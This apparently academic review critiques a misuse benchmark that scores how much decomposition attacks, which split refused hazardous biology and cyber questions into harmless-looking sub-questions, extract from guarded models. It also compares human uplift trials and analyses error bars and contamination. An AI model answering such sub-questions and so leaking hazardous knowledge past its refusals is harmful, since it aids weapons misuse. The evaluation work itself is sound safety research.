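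They then pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing the results. It estimates that access to the models multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Multiplying this ratio across the tasks in a longer project would be wrong, because people who succeed at one task tend to succeed at others. For the core sequence as a whole, the same statistical model gives a ratio of 1.32.

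The volunteers with models did get further. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more of them completed the step than volunteers without models. They also sent their first requests for materials sooner, but asked for the correct materials about as often as the others did. The models often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and a novice has little chance of noticing these errors. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle cells.

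The trial tested ordinary assistance from mid-2025 models with the companies' safety classifiers switched off, and it did not test questions split into harmless-looking parts. Its weak result therefore isn't evidence that safeguards work or that decomposition attacks fail. It does suggest that a gain in knowledge can lead to a smaller gain in laboratory performance. A real adversary would also have to obtain the equipment and materials that the researchers supplied, but newer models may make fewer of the errors that held the volunteers back.

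### Whether a weak model can stand in for a person

Brown and colleagues argue that a helpful-only model can be a cheap, imperfect substitute for a non-expert. In their example, a weak model represents someone with beginner-to-intermediate programming skill. It works through the stages of a cyberattack and hands the hard parts to a guarded model. The practical case for this is strong. Hong and colleagues needed 153 people and a laboratory for eight weeks to compare two conditions. Unlike a volunteer, a weak model can also attempt the same question repeatedly with no memory of earlier attempts.

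But a person has resources that BSD's weak model lacks, and so may rely less on the target model. Someone looking for the Bluewick recipe can search the web, judge which sources to trust and ask a friend who works in a bottling plant.

People also fail to use help that a program would use. In Hong and colleagues' trial, volunteers exchanged anywhere from almost no text to 1.4 million tokens with the models, and 40% never uploaded an image. Zhang and colleagues found that the models alone often outscored the novices using them. On LAB-Bench, which tests practical research tasks, the best model alone scored 60.5%, while assisted novices scored 42.2%. When assisted novices said they were 100% confident, they were right only about 45% of the time. An adversary like that might ask poor sub-questions and stop at the first plausible answer, in which case a test that uses a patient weak model as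 the adversary would overstate the danger.

Research that uses models to simulate people gives another reason to doubt that a BSD score reflects real danger. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) found that GPT-4o failed to reproduce human biases and introduced its own, so the simulation and the human experiment led to different findings. *What Would GPT Click* (2026) advises designers not to rely on language models to predict what people will do, even in simple tests of where they click. Both studies asked models to imitate human behaviour, whereas BSD only needs its weak model to be as ignorant as a novice. But the way that model chooses and uses sub-questions still affects the score.

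A real adversary could also use the weak model as a tool. A novice who can't work out how to split a question could have an open model write the sub-questions, then search the web for whatever the target refuses to answer. That combination may be more capable than either the novice or the weak model alone, and BSD doesn't test it.

No published trial seems to have had people deliberately split forbidden questions into harmless-looking ones. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of the novices with models gave no sign of difficulty with safeguards, and take this as evidence that the safeguards hardly hinder misuse. But novices who didn't mention refusals may not have met any. Some of the study's problems may have been similar to WMDP's questions, which models with safeguards freely answer.

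Researchers could run a trial of split questions using a harmless secret, the recipe for Bluewick. They could train a model to refuse to discuss Bluewick, then ask two groups of volunteers to recover the recipe. One group would have the internet and an open model, and the other would also have the guarded model. Running the usual simulated adversary on the same task would show how far its uplift differs from the volunteers'.

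### What fifty questions can show

Even as a measure of what a weak model gains, BSD's scores are less precise than they look. If an adversary answers N questions once each and gets a share p of them right, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p)/N)

With p at 50% and N at 50, the standard error is 7.1 percentage points. Most of BSD's results have errors of 2 to 3 points, marked "±", but the paper never defines the symbol.

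*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates two sources of error. A model may answer the same question differently on different runs, and a different but equally good set of questions might have been easier or harder. More runs reduce only the first kind of error. The second matters to anyone who wants to know about hazardous biology in general and not just about these fifty questions.

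The printed errors are too small to include the second kind. For example, the ordinary decomposition attack on Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 41.6% ± 2.1 over five runs of fifty questions, or 250 answers. If those answers had come from 250 different questions, the standard error would be 3.1 points. Repeating fifty questions five times can't give a more precise estimate than that, so the 2.1 must leave out the error from the choice of questions.

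If the 2.1 points are the standard error of the average over five runs, we can estimate the full error. The variance of a single answer is 0.416 × 0.584, or 0.243. Variation between runs accounts for 250 × 0.021², or 0.110, which leaves 0.133 for differences between questions. The full standard error is then

√(0.133/50 + 0.110/250) ≈ 0.056

or 5.6 points, more than twice the printed figure. (Some scores rest on fewer runs. Five full runs of fifty questions can only give a multiple of 0.4%, and GPT-5's 45.3% isn't one. It fits 68 right answers out of 150, which would be three runs.)

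Related questions make the score even less certain. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that accounting for groups of related questions could more than triple the standard errors on two popular tests. About half of BSD's biology questions came from a round that covered ten topics. In the extreme case where the fifty questions formed 25 pairs whose answers were always both right or both wrong, the standard error at a score of 50% would be 10 points.

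The usual formula is also unreliable for short tests. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated many small benchmarks and found that the standard 95% intervals contained the true value too rarely. With 100 questions, they did so 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which cannot extend below zero. GPT-5 answered 1.3% ± 1.0 of BSD's questions when asked directly, and doubling that error to get a 95% interval gives a range that extends below zero. For one right answer out of fifty, the Wilson interval runs from 0.4% to 10.5%.

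The difference between two scores can be more precise than either score, because both come from the same questions and a hard question lowers both. Wang's rule of thumb is that the difference has about the same standard error as one score. For BSD, that standard error is about 7 points, so a difference has to exceed 14 points to pass the usual 5% test. If the two scores were unrelated, it would have to exceed about 20. Both thresholds assume a single run, and averaging over several runs would lower them somewhat.

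| Comparison on BSD's biology questions | Difference in points | Above 14? | Above 20? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5: improved decomposition attack against best jailbreak | 31.9 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5: improved attack against guessing | 25.6 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5: improved attack against Qwen2.5-7B answering its own sub-questions | 17.4 to 23.0 | Yes | In part |
| o3: improved attack against ordinary attack | 16.8 | Yes | No |
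| Claude 3.7 Sonnet: improved attack against ordinary attack | 12.8 | No | No |
| o3: improved attack against best jailbreak | 12.1 | No | No |
| Qwen2.5-72B: with GPT-5 against alone | 10 | No | No |
| GPT-5: improved attack against ordinary attack | 5.3 | No | No |

The main finding, that GPT-5 leaks knowledge despite its refusals, still holds. The claim to the best result on o3 is doubtful, and the 3-point lead on GPT-4o could easily be chance. The improved attack beat the ordinary one on six of seven targets, which is slightly stronger evidence for it than the individual rows provide. But all seven comparisons use the same fifty questions, so they aren't seven independent tests.

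Brown and colleagues could settle some of the doubtful cases without writing new questions, by comparing the attacks question by question. Readers can't do this from the published averages. Reducing the standard error of a score to 2 points would take about 625 questions, which would require about 82,000 candidates at the pipeline's yield of 57 questions from 7,500.

### Cybersecurity and other subjects

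BSD's uplift on cybersecurity is modest and, with only 15 questions, very uncertain. The standard error of a score near 50% is 13 points, and an adversary who gets eight of the 15 right has a Wilson interval from 30% to 75%. By the same rule of thumb, a difference must be about 25 points to be statistically significant, so the true uplift could be zero or as large as in biology.

A small gain in knowledge may also matter more in cybersecurity than in biology. An attacker can run a faulty program on their own machine, read the error message and ask another question within minutes. The corresponding steps in biology take longer and need equipment.

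BSD has no questions on chemistry or on weapons other than biological ones, and a model's result in biology is a poor predictor of its results in those areas. A developer may train its model to refuse questions about dangerous pathogens much more firmly than questions about toxic chemicals.

### When someone has already seen the questions

A model can score well on a test because its training data included the questions and answers, a problem known as contamination. The effect of contamination on uplift depends on which model has seen them. If the weak model has, the baseline rises and the uplift shrinks.

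If only the target model has memorised the benchmark's answers, a decomposition attack gains less from this than a direct request or a jailbreak does, because the target never receives the original question. For example, a target that has memorised "rosemary extract" as the answer to a Bluewick question is no better at explaining why flower dyes fade. Contamination of the target would therefore make decomposition look weaker by comparison.

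BSD is better protected than most benchmarks because its questions are new and access is restricted. But the questions are based on WMDP, and models may perform unusually well on WMDP's topics. A developer with access could also train its model to refuse these fifty questions and their likely sub-questions. That would lower the misuse rate but leave the rest of the model's hazardous knowledge as easy to reach as before.

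Human studies have the same problem. A few of Zhang and colleagues' volunteers found questions from two of the benchmarks posted in full online. The researchers stopped collecting data early on one of the two benchmarks, a set of expert questions called Humanity's Last Exam. Assisted novices also had their clearest lead over the best model working alone on this test, scoring 27.8% to its 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this lead to the back-and-forth between person and model, but some of it may have come from answers volunteers found online.

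### Ranking models and safeguards

A benchmark that can't measure absolute danger may still rank models correctly. Suppose a human adversary gains only half as much from any target model as Qwen2.5-7B does. Uplifts of 20 and 40 points would become 10 and 20, and the second model would still be more dangerous. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* uses pairwise comparisons for a similar reason, since they are simpler than calibrating one scale of danger across many kinds of harm.

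The order can change if people and weak models benefit from different things. A model's skill at examining photographs of cell cultures might help a novice a lot but wouldn't raise its score on BSD, where all the questions are text. A weak model can also use a dense technical reply that a novice would give up on.

Because of sampling error, models with close scores can't be ranked reliably. Under the improved attack, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are less than 5 points apart, which is too close to tell which leaks less. The scores of o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro are too close to rank either. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 both leak at least 30 points less on these questions than either o3-mini or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

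BSD is probably most useful for comparing two versions of the same model, such as one with a new safeguard and one without. The two versions will give the same answer to most questions, so much of the error cancels. Wang estimates that on a 164-question programming test, comparing similar models question by question and averaging over many runs reduces the smallest detectable difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4. If this method worked similarly on a fifty-question test, a developer could detect a change of 4 to 7 points.

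A developer can't tell from a ranking whether its safest model is safe enough to release. Someone has to connect the scores to what people can do with a model's help, for example by running human trials on two or three models with very different benchmark scores. If the higher-scoring models also helped novices more, developers would have better grounds for using the cheap benchmark on the many versions that never get a human trial.
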